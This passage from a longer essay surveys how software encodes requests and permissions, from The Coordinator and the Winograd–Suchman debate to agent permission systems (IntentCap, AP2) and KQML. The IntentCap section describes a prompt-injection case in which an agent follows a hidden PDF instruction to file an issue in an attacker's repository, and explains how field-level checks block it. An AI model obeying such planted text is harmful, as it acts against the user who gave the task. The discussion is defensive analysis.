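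GRE, a financial services firm, installed the program at 26 sites for more routine work. A branch manager could use it to request a commission payment from head office and ask for an answer by the next day. Head office might reply that it needed more information, and the program logged any unexplained delay.

Flores and colleagues acknowledge that new users sometimes found The Coordinator's categories restrictive. They admit that always offering "Free-form" as an alternative did not fully solve this, because once a "Request" label exists, people can take a message without it as not being a request. A worker can then no longer hint at something and wait to see whether a colleague takes it up. The labels also carried different overtones in different countries. The programmers who adapted The Coordinator to Italian had to avoid the usual word for "request", because in Italy only the government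 requests things and other people "invite".

### Suchman's objection

In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, used The Coordinator as the main example in a critique of all such systems. She rejected the idea that a speaker has a finished intention and then finds words for it. Researchers who analyze recordings of conversations have found that speakers adjust what they are doing as their hearers respond, even mid-sentence. Someone who begins "I was wondering about Thursday" may be about to ask a favor or offer one, and may decide which only after seeing the other person's face. A program that asks for the label first requires a decision the speaker has not yet made.

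Suchman's other objection concerns power. She describes systems of categories as ordering devices, which people use to control others or to resist control. Her example comes from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who studied how American teenagers in the 1960s talked about cars. Adults had categorized them as "teenagers", but some of the teenagers invented their own category, "hotrodder", with detailed rules about cars and clothes, and decided for themselves who belonged. With The Coordinator, by contrast, the designers chose the categories and the employer brought in the program. The program also kept a record that colleagues and managers could use to hold someone to a promise.

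Suchman points out that the program's designers recommended it as a remedy for a "panicked, confused atmosphere", but also wrote that it worked best where authority was stable and people felt secure in their positions. She concludes that it helped to reproduce an existing order. She also cites field reports in which users adopted some features and ignored others as it suited them. In her view, if the program succeeded, it may have been because people could adapt it rather than because its theory of language was right.

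### Winograd's reply and Suchman's rejoinder

In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) answers that Suchman mistook a tool for a theory of human behavior. He agrees that no system of categories can describe everything people do when they talk. The Coordinator only gave people a shared structure for recording commitments. A notation for dance steps is similarly useful, and it doesn't stop anyone from studying dance by other means.

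Winograd's main comparison is with accounting. His grandfather ran a small business, paid for goods out of his pocket and put the customers' money back into it. This worked with an employee or two. As the business grew, he needed to know what had come in and gone out, and the tax authorities wanted records. A company with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers can't let everyone keep accounts in their own way, because one firm's books have to match another's. Winograd thinks commitments in a large organization need the same uniformity, since people who never meet can't clear up a vague promise in conversation.

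Winograd also concedes that the program and its successors did much worse among researchers at a telecommunications laboratory than with engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division. He concludes, as a rule of thumb, that people value explicit structure where they already used paper forms and resent it where they were used to writing freely. He adds that the people who will live with a set of categories should help design it, and that nobody should believe it captures everything that matters to them.

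In her rejoinder, *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) says she never denied that general categories are useful. She wants to know who defines them, and for whom. Winograd had described the program's goal as effective coordination within an organization. But its members have different interests, so somebody has to decide what counts as effective, and she thinks the answer reflects a manager's view. She also acknowledges that she based her critique on what the designers wrote and had not studied people using the program.

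Winograd and Suchman agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests, and they disagree mainly over whether "request" and "promise" are neutral terms. Winograd holds that people already make requests and promises wherever they coordinate their work, so a program that displays them only makes the work clearer. Suchman holds that making them explicit changes the work in ways that benefit some people more than others. For example, an employee who says "I'll see what I can do" keeps some freedom that she loses when she has to pick a label.

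The evidence favors Suchman on this point, because Flores and colleagues had themselves described how labels remove the chance to hint. The change orders support Winograd's view that a fixed structure can be worth that loss, although he is reporting on his own product.

An agent's list of actions gives the company that writes it more power over users than The Coordinator's labels did. The Coordinator delivered whatever the user wrote, so a badly chosen label did little harm as long as a colleague read the text. An agent that can act only through listed calls has to leave out whatever doesn't fit their fields, so the company decides which of a customer's wishes can have any effect. For example, an airline may give its agent an entry for changing a flight but none for disputing a fee. The agent is less intrusive in another respect, because the language model translates for users, who don't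 have to learn the categories or label anything.

### How a good list stops fitting

Even a list that suits everyone at first can go out of date, as Winograd explained before his debate with Suchman began. He imagines hospital software that records each patient's diet as one choice from a list, such as "no salt" or "diabetic". The dieticians then decide to limit cholesterol for some patients on each diet, so the staff have to add "no salt, low cholesterol", "diabetic, low cholesterol" and so on. If they later need a high-potassium version of each, the list doubles again. Ten such options would require 1,024 entries. Ten separate yes-or-no fields could record the same information, but the original designer could not have known that a diet would turn out to have separate parts.

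A list can also omit something because nobody recognizes it as part of the work. Winograd draws on Kaasbøll's study of nurses on a Norwegian children's ward, who compared their medication records every morning. On one fairly quiet day this took about four hours, of which at most 30 minutes was effective work on the records. Most of those 30 minutes went into short conversations that the records prompted. The nurses asked why a medicine had not arrived, reminded each other of a test or agreed to change a dose. Software that compared the records automatically would have saved the nurses the copying but also removed the occasion for these conversations.

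His remedy was to keep the fixed fields and add one for notes in ordinary language. People who want to check every action try to avoid free-text fields like this.

### Wishes that form along the way

Clarifying questions are the usual remedy for a vague request, but they help only if the user has an answer. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) considers users who do not. In its example, someone asks a model for a personal essay and dislikes the tone of the draft. The model asks what tone would be better, and the user can't say. The user realizes that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained only after seeing one new draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant.

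To train models for such cases, Kim and colleagues built a simulated user whose wishes form a tree that runs from general to specific. One branch might run from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". Let I(t) be the set of wishes that the simulated user has discovered by turn t, and R(t) the set of undiscovered wishes directly below them in the tree. After the model's response, the set grows as follows:

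I(t+1) = I(t) ∪ {wishes in R(t) that the response engages}

A response engages a wish if it asks about the wish directly or contains something that satisfies it. Suppose the user knows only that a poem should include an animal. A draft about a dog may help them discover that they want a pet, and on the next turn they can discover that they want a cat. Until then, they can say only something like "maybe another type of pet?". Options that almost match also count toward a discovery, because people learn what they want partly by seeing what they don't want.

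During training, the model earns one point for each wish it helps the user discover, and loses up to one point if its response is too long. The trees came from finished stories, news articles and drawings. A language model listed the features of each work, then made the list more abstract, step by step, until only a vague request remained.

Kim and colleagues trained several versions of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and measured the share of the wishes each version had uncovered after five turns. The score leaves out wishes that every model uncovered or that none did.

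| Task | Base model | Best score without this training | Best score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | Llama | 38.2% | 42.4% |
| Creative writing | Qwen | 39.0% | 45.2% |
| Technical writing | Llama | 49.1% | 49.0% |
| Technical writing | Qwen | 41.3% | 48.2% |
| Drawing | Llama | 45.6% | 51.6% |
| Drawing | Qwen | 47.0% | 48.9% |

The gains are moderate, and the last column shows the best of three or four trained versions. CollabLLM, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions, uncovered fewer wishes than ordinary Llama on all three tasks. This is partly due to the test's design, since the simulated user can't answer an open question about a wish it hasn't yet discovered.

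Testing with real people is therefore more informative. Kim and colleagues asked 75 crowdworkers to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for ordinary Qwen and 72% for Qwen with instructions to help users explore. Each group had about 25 people, so the difference between 84% and 80% is about one person.

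The trained model reached high ratings earlier in the conversation, and several participants said it seemed to anticipate what they wanted. Others found its options overwhelming, or complained that it discarded an idea they had asked it to adjust. Participants truly changed their minds in only four of the 75 conversations, which fits the assumption that wishes mostly become more specific.

These findings count more against having an agent carry out a first request in one go than against giving it a fixed list of actions. Kim and colleagues mention an agent that books the best itinerary it can find and never shows the user an unusual trip she would have preferred. An agent with only three actions, for searching, holding and booking, could avoid this mistake by showing her several trips first. A plan written before the agent has read anything, as in CaMeL, suits such a user less well, because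 she may need a new plan each time she sees results. The trees are finite lists of wishes, but the language model could write them only because the finished work already existed.

Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their model assumes people's wishes exist before the conversation. If people instead form their wishes during it, the assistant influences what they come to want. Suchman's question then applies to the options the assistant shows, even if it has no fixed list.

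### Contracts with gaps

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, reach a similar conclusion from contract theory. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), they compare the reward function that a designer gives an AI system with the contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every circumstance. Real contracts never do, because the parties can't foresee everything, writing down everything they can foresee would be too expensive, and some of what matters to them can't be proved in court.

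Contracts work anyway because people fill the gaps from outside the text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the reward does not depend on the vase, the robot has no reason to avoid breaking it. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes would walk around the vase. He knows his employer would object to the breakage, and the law and workplace customs supply terms that nobody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a similar ability to work out how a community would fill a gap.

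Their argument is about goals, and it applies only in part to lists of actions. A system that maximizes an incomplete reward may do damage in pursuit of it, while a system with an incomplete list is merely unable to do some things. If the robot can move only along a marked path, it can't break a vase beside the path, even if nobody thought of vases, but it can still break one on the path. A closed list likewise protects against actions that nobody foresaw, but not against circumstances in which a listed action does harm. In the dentist example, the assistant could reveal the reason for the absence with send_message, which was on its list. Adding more entries would not have given it the judgment it needed about when to use send_message.

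Contract theory even supports the use of closed lists. Economists use the term residual control for the right to decide what happens in situations a contract doesn't cover. A closed list withholds this right from the agent, because anything unlisted goes back to a person or doesn't happen. Some powers of attorney work the same way, authorizing a representative only to sell one house. The owner limits the power because she can't foresee everything the representative might otherwise do. A list can therefore still limit what an agent may do, even though the theory gives reason to doubt that it can express what a user wants.

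### Open requests and limits on effects

Critics of closed lists would let users make requests in ordinary language and have the agent ask questions or show examples when a request was unclear. Developers would limit the effects the agent can have, but not what anyone can say to it. Some recent protocols already let agents address each other in ordinary language, and some agents write code instead of choosing from a list of calls.

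The questions would resemble what Winograd calls a conversation for clarification. When a doctor says "Give the patient some diazine," the nurse may ask about the dose, or whether to give it now or with the morning medicines. She asks until she and the doctor understand each other well enough for her to act. That doesn't require a perfectly precise instruction, which she could never get.

For the dentist appointment, limits on effects might let the assistant read both sisters' calendars and draft any message. It could send messages only to the sister and the dental practice, and move no more than one event without asking. The cap on a shop's refunds described earlier is also a limit on effects, since it holds no matter how a customer words a request or how the agent interprets it.

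One objection to this case is that open language gives a checker nothing definite to check. The Coordinator could detect an overdue request because the sender had chosen a label and a date. It could not have determined whether "Noon?" meant lunch or a deadline, so it left that to the recipient. A program that guards an agent can't always leave such questions to someone else. Suppose the sister replies, "Fine, but I need the car back by eleven." An appointment at ten may break that condition, depending on how long the treatment and the drive take, and a fixed rule about recipients or calendar events won't catch this. A second language model could judge it, but an attacker may be able to fool that model too, as the injections that got past PIGuard showed.

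Limits on effects avoid part of this difficulty, but they work only if software can recognize the effect. To enforce a cap on payments, code must be able to read the amount of every payment, which in practice means that payment must be a listed action with a field for the amount. Limits on effects therefore still require a fixed list of the actions through which an agent can do damage. This list can be much shorter than a list of everything people might ask for, because it has to cover only the harms the developer wants to prevent, but someone still has to foresee those harms.

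Other effects never pass through such a point. "Don't tell work why" limits what the manager comes to know. In Austin's terms, this is a perlocutionary effect, and it depends on the manager as well as on the message. If the assistant may write to her, it could say that the user will join the meeting by phone "once the numbness wears off". The message doesn't mention a dentist, and it would pass any filter for forbidden words. To stop it, the assistant would have to recognize what the manager would infer from it, and nobody can yet guarantee that a language model will do so every time.

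## The case for a few fixed acts with permissions set for each task

A spending cap works only if payment is a listed action, but developers don't have to choose the cap when they write the list. Some designers therefore keep the list of basic actions short and stable, let agents combine the actions freely, and set permissions separately for each request. For example, an assistant would always have the same send_message action, but the people it may write to would change with each request.

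A new kind of request then needs a new permission but no new act, so the list of acts does not keep doubling the way Winograd's list of hospital diets did. The approach works only if a few acts cover what agents have to tell each other, and if something can turn each request into the right permission.

### Four verbs and their content

Mallick and Chebolu (2026), in *µACP*, get by with four acts. They designed their language for sensors and other small devices, some with less than 100 kilobytes of memory. FIPA-ACL suits such devices badly, because it has more than 20 performatives and adds hundreds of bytes to every message. Mallick and Chebolu translate its performatives as follows:

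| Verb | Basic use | FIPA-ACL performatives it can express |
|---|---|---|
| PING | Find out whether another agent is reachable | "Not understood", with an error code attached |
| TELL | Pass on something the sender believes | "Inform" |
| ASK | Ask for information or action | "Query-if"; "request", which a TELL completes once the action is done |
| OBSERVE | Deal with events as they happen | "Subscribe" |

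Suppose the user's assistant wants the sister's assistant to arrange a lift. It sends an ASK that contains the action, and the other assistant later sends a TELL that the action is done. The question "Is she free on Thursday?" is also an ASK. A program can distinguish the question from the request only by reading the content, which is a proposition for the question and an action for the request.

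Mallick and Chebolu prove that four verbs are enough for a large class of conversations. Let P be a FIPA-ACL protocol, meaning a set of rules for who may send what and when, and let τ(P) be its translation into µACP. T stands for the set of message sequences that an outside observer could see. Ignoring steps inside each agent, the theorem is:

T_FIPA(P) ⊆ T_µACP(τ(P))

Every conversation that the original protocol allows therefore has an equivalent that uses only the four verbs. The proof pairs each state of the FIPA system with a µACP state in which the agents hold the same beliefs and have the same messages waiting. It then shows that each performative leads from one matching pair to another. Induction on the length of a conversation extends this result to whole conversations.

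The theorem requires the protocol to have a finite number of states and a fixed limit on how deeply conversations can be nested. Winograd's conversation for action has a finite number of states, even though the two sisters could go on making counter-offers forever. The sister may ask her partner for the car before she answers, and he may check with his employer, as long as the protocol sets some maximum depth. If each conversation can open another without limit, no finite-state translation can reproduce the protocol.

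The inclusion also runs in only one direction. Agents can still hold every conversation the old protocol allowed, but the new version may also allow conversations the old one forbade. That is enough for a designer who cares about what agents can express, but one who wants to restrict them would also need the reverse inclusion.

### Why limiting the verbs limits little

A µACP message consists of a fixed header, a verb, a series of labelled options and a payload. If H is the average amount of information in bits, the total divides like this:

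H(message) = H(verb) + H(options | verb) + H(payload | verb, options)

The vertical bar means "given". With four verbs, the first term is at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The payload can be up to 65,535 bytes, or 524,280 bits. A program that checks only the verb therefore gets almost no information about what one agent is asking another to do.

The translation even brings back some of the old vocabulary. FIPA-ACL has performatives such as "forward" and "proxy", which one agent uses to ask another to pass on a message. Mallick and Chebolu encode each of these as an ASK or a TELL with an option that names the performative. Any verb could carry such an option, so the choice of verb conveys little about these acts.

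They also show how agents could use the four verbs to run Paxos, a standard method by which computers agree on a value even if some of them crash. One computer may promise to respect a numbered proposal (a commissive, in Searle's terms), and another may instruct its peers to accept a value (a directive). The agents send both as a TELL with a ballot number and a value, and the receiver has to tell them apart by the sender's role.

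Mallick and Chebolu also ran a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, on groups of three to seven agents. It found no faults. They had left the payloads out of the model, which is reasonable for a test of message delivery and memory use, but it means the check covered none of the content that determines what the agents do.

Anyone who wants to limit an agent therefore has to set limits on the content fields, and the right limits depend on the task.

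### A well-formed call that nobody wanted

A user asks an agent to extract the tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and file one issue in org/proj, a project's repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. An issue is an entry in the project's list of problems and tasks. One of the PDFs contains a hidden instruction to create the issue in attacker/repo instead. The agent follows it, calling the right function with the right kind of value in every field, including a repository name in the repository field.

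*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) uses this example to explain why a correctly typed call can still be unwanted. A schema can require a string, and an allowlist can exclude known bad addresses, but neither can express the rule that a PDF must never choose the repository. Even without an attacker, the model may mistake a table heading for the repository's name if the extraction software returns all the text of a PDF in one string.

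Their system, IntentCap, therefore assigns each field of a permission to one source, and rejects a value that comes from anywhere else. It recognizes four sources:

| Source | What it may supply | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, the chosen objects, the destinations and any approvals | The two PDFs and org/proj |
| Workflow instructions, such as a manual | The procedure | Extract, save, then report |
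| Tool schemas | The functions the agent can call, and their fields | create_issue |
| The runtime environment, such as files and tool results | Observed values | The figures in the tables |

Zheng and colleagues call this field ownership. CaMeL's labels also record where a value came from, but its developers write a policy for each tool, while IntentCap builds a new permission for each task. It does so in four steps:

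1. Ordinary code labels each input by the channel through which it arrived. A message from the user counts as the user's request, and anything a tool returns counts as runtime environment.
2. A component called the intent issuer works out the most that the user has authorized. It uses structured parts of the request, such as selected files, named destinations and explicit approvals.
3. A language model proposes a lease, which is a short-lived permission for one operation.
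4. A deterministic checker compares the proposed call with the lease and allows or denies it before anything happens.

For the GitHub issue, the lease would contain roughly this:

```
operation:   create_issue
repository:  org/proj       (copied from the user's request)
body:        text that the model writes from the PDFs
budget:      one issue
expires:     after first use
```

The repository field needs a witness, a pointer to the place in the user's request where the value appears. The value attacker/repo has no witness, so the checker denies the call. The body doesn't need a witness because it is a data field, which the PDFs are supposed to influence.

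An agent's lease can't permit anything the user didn't authorize, and a lease that the agent passes to a helper can't permit anything outside the agent's own lease. The language model can ask for fewer repositories or a shorter time, but it can't add a destination. An attacker who controls the model completely could still make it propose useless leases and could influence what the issue says.

The checker also updates its records each time it allows a call. After the first issue, the budget is zero, so the checker rejects a second identical call. Type checks on individual calls don't catch the repeat, since both calls are well formed.

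Field ownership has a drawback when it isn't clear whose words the agent is reading, as when a user pastes a colleague's email into the chat. IntentCap does not let text like this fill any field that carries authority. If the email names the repository and the user adds "file it there", the user would presumably still have to name the repository themselves.

### Tests on recorded events

Zheng and colleagues tested the checker on events from AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. It wrongly accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive events, and it did so without refusing everything. In a stand-in for tau2-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions and passed 2,554 of the 2,556 applicable checks against correct answers.

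They then removed the distinction between sources, so that the checker treated all four as one trusted context. It now accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied, or 94%, because the only fault it could have detected in them was where a value had come from. Merging only two of the sources let through between 43% and 50% of the events, depending on the pair.

In another test, Zheng and colleagues wrote seven multi-step workflows to exploit the lack of field ownership. A set of rules that checked each call's properties but not the source of each field accepted the unsafe action in all seven. The test has few cases, all written by the system's designers, so it illustrates the problem more than it measures how common it is.

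All the benchmark results come from replays, in which the checker judged events that others had recorded. No live agent reacted to a refusal by trying something else, and no attacker adapted to the system. Zero errors in 3,746 would put the true error rate below about 0.1% if attacks were random draws from the same collection, but attackers choose their methods. One who knew about IntentCap would aim at the labels or at how the system generates leases. Zheng and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, along with measuring how often an attack on a complete agent succeeds.

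### What a user signed in 2025

Payments raise the same problem, where it matters to courts and banks. A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know whether the customer authorized it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide evidence of this. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes "mandates", which are digital records of what a user has allowed, signed cryptographically so that any later change can be detected.

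The first version had an intent mandate for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. AP2's developers illustrated it with this request:

| Field | Value in the example | What ordinary code can check |
|---|---|---|
| Description in natural language | "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" | Nothing about its meaning |
| Merchants | Empty | Nothing, since it names no shop |
| Product numbers | Empty | Nothing, since it names no product |
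| Refundable | Yes | Whether the shop offers a refund |
| Expiry | 15:00 UTC on September 16, 2025 | Whether the mandate is still valid |
| User must confirm the cart | No | Whether the agent may go ahead alone |

Nearly everything the user cares about is in the description, which is a free-text field. The typed fields would allow any refundable purchase before three o'clock, such as a refrigerator, and the example has no price limit. In the same documentation, the agent's cart contains a $120 pair called "Cool Shoes Max". A person could compare this with the description and ask about the color and size, but a program that relied on the typed fields would have no basis for rejecting the cart.

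This mandate contained a sentence that could express the user's wish and fields that expressed little of it. Code could check only the fields. A signature on the whole record proved that the user had agreed to both parts, but it didn't make the sentence any easier to enforce.

### Open and closed mandates

As late as April 2026, AP2's home page still described separate Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates. Version 0.2 replaced them with a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it may pay. Each can be open, meaning it contains limits, or closed, meaning it applies to one finished purchase.

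If the user is present, she sees the final cart and signs closed mandates herself. If she wants the agent to buy something later, the process has more steps:

1. The shopping agent writes an open mandate of each type.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, shows them to the user. It has to run on ordinary code, without a language model.
3. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
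4. When the agent has found something to buy, the shop signs the cart. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of the cart, a short code computed from its exact contents.
5. The shop compares the cart with the limits in the Checkout Mandate. The company that supplies the payment credentials does the same with the Payment Mandate.

The documentation defines ten kinds of limit. A Checkout Mandate can restrict the shops and the items. A Payment Mandate can restrict the amount, the recipient, the card or account, the payment service and the date. It can also set a schedule and a total budget for repeated payments, or tie the payment to a particular Checkout Mandate. In one example, the agent has an hour to buy one pair of gold sneakers in a women's size 9 from one shop for at most $200, and it finds them for $199.

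Ordinary code can check all of this. Suppose the mandate requires one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with red shoes and socks passes, but a cart with one red pair of shoes, one blue pair and no socks fails, even though both colors are allowed and the number of items is right. The software has to match each item in the cart to its own requirement and leave no requirement unmet.

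None of the ten limits holds a plain-language description of what the user wants, so "cool red shoes in my size" has to become a list of product numbers. AP2's developers give two other typical requests. The first, to buy a certain pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, fits the limits almost perfectly. The second is to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The limits cover the number of tickets and the price, but not closeness to the stage. The agent would need a list of acceptable tickets, and that list may not exist until the sale opens.

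Developers can define new kinds of limit, but must supply a name, a schema and a method of checking each one. A shop whose software doesn't recognize a limit has to treat it as failed, and may bring the user back to approve the purchase. Developers can therefore add limits safely, but a new limit is useful only once shops and payment companies have adopted it.

Even a typed limit can be ambiguous. The documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, and the sneaker example correctly gives $200 as 20000. But the short example beside the definition gives the maximum as 100.50. A program that follows the definition would reject this value or read it as about one dollar, while a person would read it as $100.50.

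AP2's developers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent. A malicious product page may lead the agent to choose badly, but only among the listed items and within the price limit. This works like a cap on a shop's refunds, except that the user sets the limits for each purchase.

### Who defines the limits

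In *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google announced the transfer of AP2 together with version 0.2. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group known for passkeys, confirmed on April 28 that it had received AP2 from Google and a related framework, Verifiable Intent, from Mastercard. Verifiable Intent turns a user's authorization into evidence that a bank or card network can check for itself.

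Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing the payment standard. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group, which works on how users delegate tasks to agents. Suchman asked who defines the categories and for whom. In this case, the leaders come mostly from the payment and technology companies that will run the system. That makes adoption more likely, but a limit that mainly helps customers, such as a ban on paid product placement, would need one of these companies to support it.

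Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without coordination, protocols will represent consent and its limits in different ways. Another body, EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has already published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that the framework would let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer authorized, information they don't routinely exchange today.

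AP2 is also at an early stage of use. Developers can run its sample agents, but these work with simulated payment companies, and the documentation describes fully delegated purchases as a near-future use. AP2's design for setting permissions by task is detailed, but there is no published evidence yet on how well those permissions match what shoppers want.

### Something still has to write the permission

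The main objection to per-task permission is that it moves the hard part of the problem to an earlier step, where the user's request has to be translated from ordinary language into typed limits, the only kind a program can enforce. If a language model misreads the request, it writes the wrong permission. Later checks only test whether the agent kept to that permission, so they don't catch the mistake.

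Both systems leave part of this step unprotected. IntentCap's checker doesn't trust the model that proposes leases, but it has to trust the intent issuer, which sets the limit on what the user has authorized. If the issuer sets that limit incorrectly, leases are narrowed from the wrong limit. AP2's specification doesn't cover how a shopping agent works out what the user wants. The agent may have to read shops' product pages before it can list acceptable items, so an injection in those pages could affect the mandate before the user signs it.

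A signature can make a mistranslation worse for the user, because AP2's developers intend mandates to serve as evidence in disputes. If the agent lists the wrong size and the user approves the list with a fingerprint, the shop can show that she agreed to it.

One answer is to let users select instead of describe. In the PDF example, the user picks two files and names a repository, and ordinary code can read those choices without interpreting a sentence. This works well when the user already knows the objects involved, but it helps less when someone wants "cool" shoes and hasn't seen any yet.

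Another answer is to show the user the translation before it takes effect, as AP2's trusted surface does. She can catch a visible error, such as a price limit of $2,000 instead of $200, but an omission is harder to notice. The CaMeL paper also warns that people who approve many such screens tend to stop reading them. She could instead approve the finished cart, which also suits people who discover what they want by looking at options, but AP2's developers note that an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job. The open mandate is useful mainly when she is absent, which is also when a mistake in it does the most harm.

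Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a more general answer. They accept that the translation, which they call "intent compilation", can't remove all ambiguity, but argue that it turns hidden guesses into visible decisions about whether to act, ask or stop. Their example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." The compiled version lets the agent hold a fare by itself if the flight is domestic, in the same cabin and at most $200 more expensive. The agent must refer an international trip to a person, and must ask for the new meeting time if it is missing.

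They describe the actions an agent may take alone as a delegation envelope. If A is the set of available actions, the envelope D is:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

The symbol ∧ means "and". An action belongs to D only if it fits what the user asked for (σ), rests on acceptable evidence (ε), follows a permitted procedure (π) and lies within the agent's authority (ι). Booking a cheap flight that the agent found by using an outdated travel policy would fail the test for evidence, even if the flight suited the traveler. Armesto and Kolb add a separate test for sequences of actions, because an institution may let one person both draft and approve payments, but forbid that person from approving a payment they drafted.

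Often nobody can settle these tests with certainty, because they depend on how someone reads a sentence or a document. Armesto and Kolb therefore also define a probabilistic version, in which riskier actions need more confidence. An agent might draft an email if it is 80% sure that all four tests hold, but buy a ticket only at 99%. But a language model may have to supply the estimate, and an attacker may be able to influence that estimate. The system would then lose the firm guarantee that made typed limits attractive.

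Their compiled example also contains phrases such as "same cabin unless approved", and something has to decide what counts as approval. They present the framework as a research agenda and report no experiments, so nobody knows yet how often such a translation would be right. The framework does give designers a sensible rule, which is to ask the user when a field such as the meeting time is empty. Constrained decoding can instead force a model to fill the field with a guess.

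For the dentist appointment, a compiled permission might add two lines to the limits on events and recipients suggested earlier:

```
move_event:         dentist-0412 only, once
send_message:       to the sister or the dental practice
reason for absence: keep from everyone at work
any other message:  ask the user first
```

Ordinary code can enforce the first two lines. The last line handles the manager's question about Thursday better than the original list did, because the assistant has to ask the user before it replies. The third line still depends on recognizing what a message reveals, but that dependence matters less if the user sees every message to a colleague.

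The translator had to guess that the assistant should be allowed to write to the practice, because the user never mentioned doing so. Under a strict rule that every recipient must appear in her request, the assistant could have changed her calendar but not the booking. To catch that error on an approval screen, she would have to notice that a recipient was missing.

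## What became of KQML and FIPA-ACL, the standard lists of speech acts

When a user's assistant writes to a dental practice, the practice's software must treat a request as a request, and a confirmed booking as a promise to keep the slot free. If two companies wrote the two programs, the programs need a shared definition of each act. In the 1990s, researchers tried to provide these definitions with standard lists of speech acts, first KQML and then FIPA-ACL. Developers used both for years, so their history is evidence on whether the acts in a standard list keep the same meaning for everyone who uses it.

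### KQML and the Knowledge Sharing Effort

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a project that the US defense research agency DARPA started around 1990. The researchers wanted teams to be able to reuse each other's knowledge bases, which are stores of facts and rules that a program can reason with. *Evaluation of KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Mayfield, Labrou and Finin, 1996) describes the project's four working groups. One developed KIF, a common logical language for writing facts. Another looked for constructs that existing languages for representing knowledge had in common, and a third collected shared ontologies. The fourth, the External Interfaces Group, worked on how running systems exchange information, and KQML was one of its main results.

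Because other groups dealt with facts and terms, KQML could leave them out. A program writes its content in any language it likes and wraps it in a KQML message. Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999), in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, divide such a message into three layers. In their example, a program called joe asks a server for the price of IBM shares:

| Layer | Field | Value | Purpose |
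|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Performative | ask-one | Asks for a single answer |
| Message | Language | LPROLOG | Names the language of the content |
| Message | Ontology | NYSE-TICKS | Names the source that defines terms such as PRICE |
| Content | Content | (PRICE IBM ?price) | Holds the question, with ?price as the blank |
| Communication | Sender | joe | Identifies who is asking |
| Communication | Receiver | stock-server | Identifies who should answer |
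| Communication | Reply-with | ibm-stock | Gives a label for the answer to repeat |

The server answers with the performative "tell", the content (PRICE IBM 14) and the label ibm-stock, which lets joe match the answer to the question. Software can route the two messages without interpreting what they say about shares.

Labrou and Finin (1997), in *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification*, list 36 performatives. These are some of the main ones:

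- "Ask-if" asks whether a statement is true. "Ask-all" asks for every matching answer in one reply, and "stream-all" asks for the same answers in separate messages.
- "Tell" passes on a statement, and "achieve" asks the receiver to make a statement true in its physical surroundings.
- "Subscribe" asks for updates whenever an answer changes.
- "Advertise" announces which messages an agent is able and willing to handle.
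- "Recommend-one" asks a go-between, called a facilitator, to name an agent that can handle a message. "Broker-one" asks the facilitator to get the answer itself.

Several KQML message types differ only in how the sender wants the answer delivered. Labrou and Finin acknowledge that this is unusual in speech-act theory, where "ask-all" and "stream-all" would count as the same act.

### How one language became several

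KQML's designers wanted many kinds of programs to use it, so they made its list of performatives flexible. An agent could support as few as one or two, and developers could add new ones if they agreed on the meanings. The main restriction was that any agent that used a reserved performative had to use it in the standard way.

But the standard way was hard to determine. Mayfield and colleagues called the semantics an open issue, because developers had only descriptions in ordinary English. The list also changed. Ten of the 31 names in Mayfield and colleagues' table, including "evaluate", "reply" and "monitor", are missing from the 1997 proposal. Labrou and Finin describe their changes to the performatives and their meanings as significant, and no official body existed to accept or reject them.

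Even "tell" had more than one published meaning. In Labrou and Finin's list, it means that a statement is in the sender's knowledge base or that the sender can prove it. A formal definition that Labrou and colleagues summarize also requires the sender to know that the receiver wants the information. This rules out unrequested news, so they suggest adding a "proactive-tell" for it. In their chapter of the textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh describe a receiver that adds whatever it is told to its own knowledge base.

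These differences affect what programs do. Suppose the stock server sends two programs the same correctly formed message, with an hour-old price of 14 for IBM. The program that follows the textbook's description now believes that IBM costs 14. The program that follows the formal definition knows only that the server believes this, and may check elsewhere before it buys.

In 1999, Labrou and colleagues reported that different implementations of KQML generally could not work together. Some causes were trivial, such as small differences in syntax and in how systems named their agents. Each project had also written its own software for sending messages and registering agents.

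### FIPA-ACL and the meaning of "inform"

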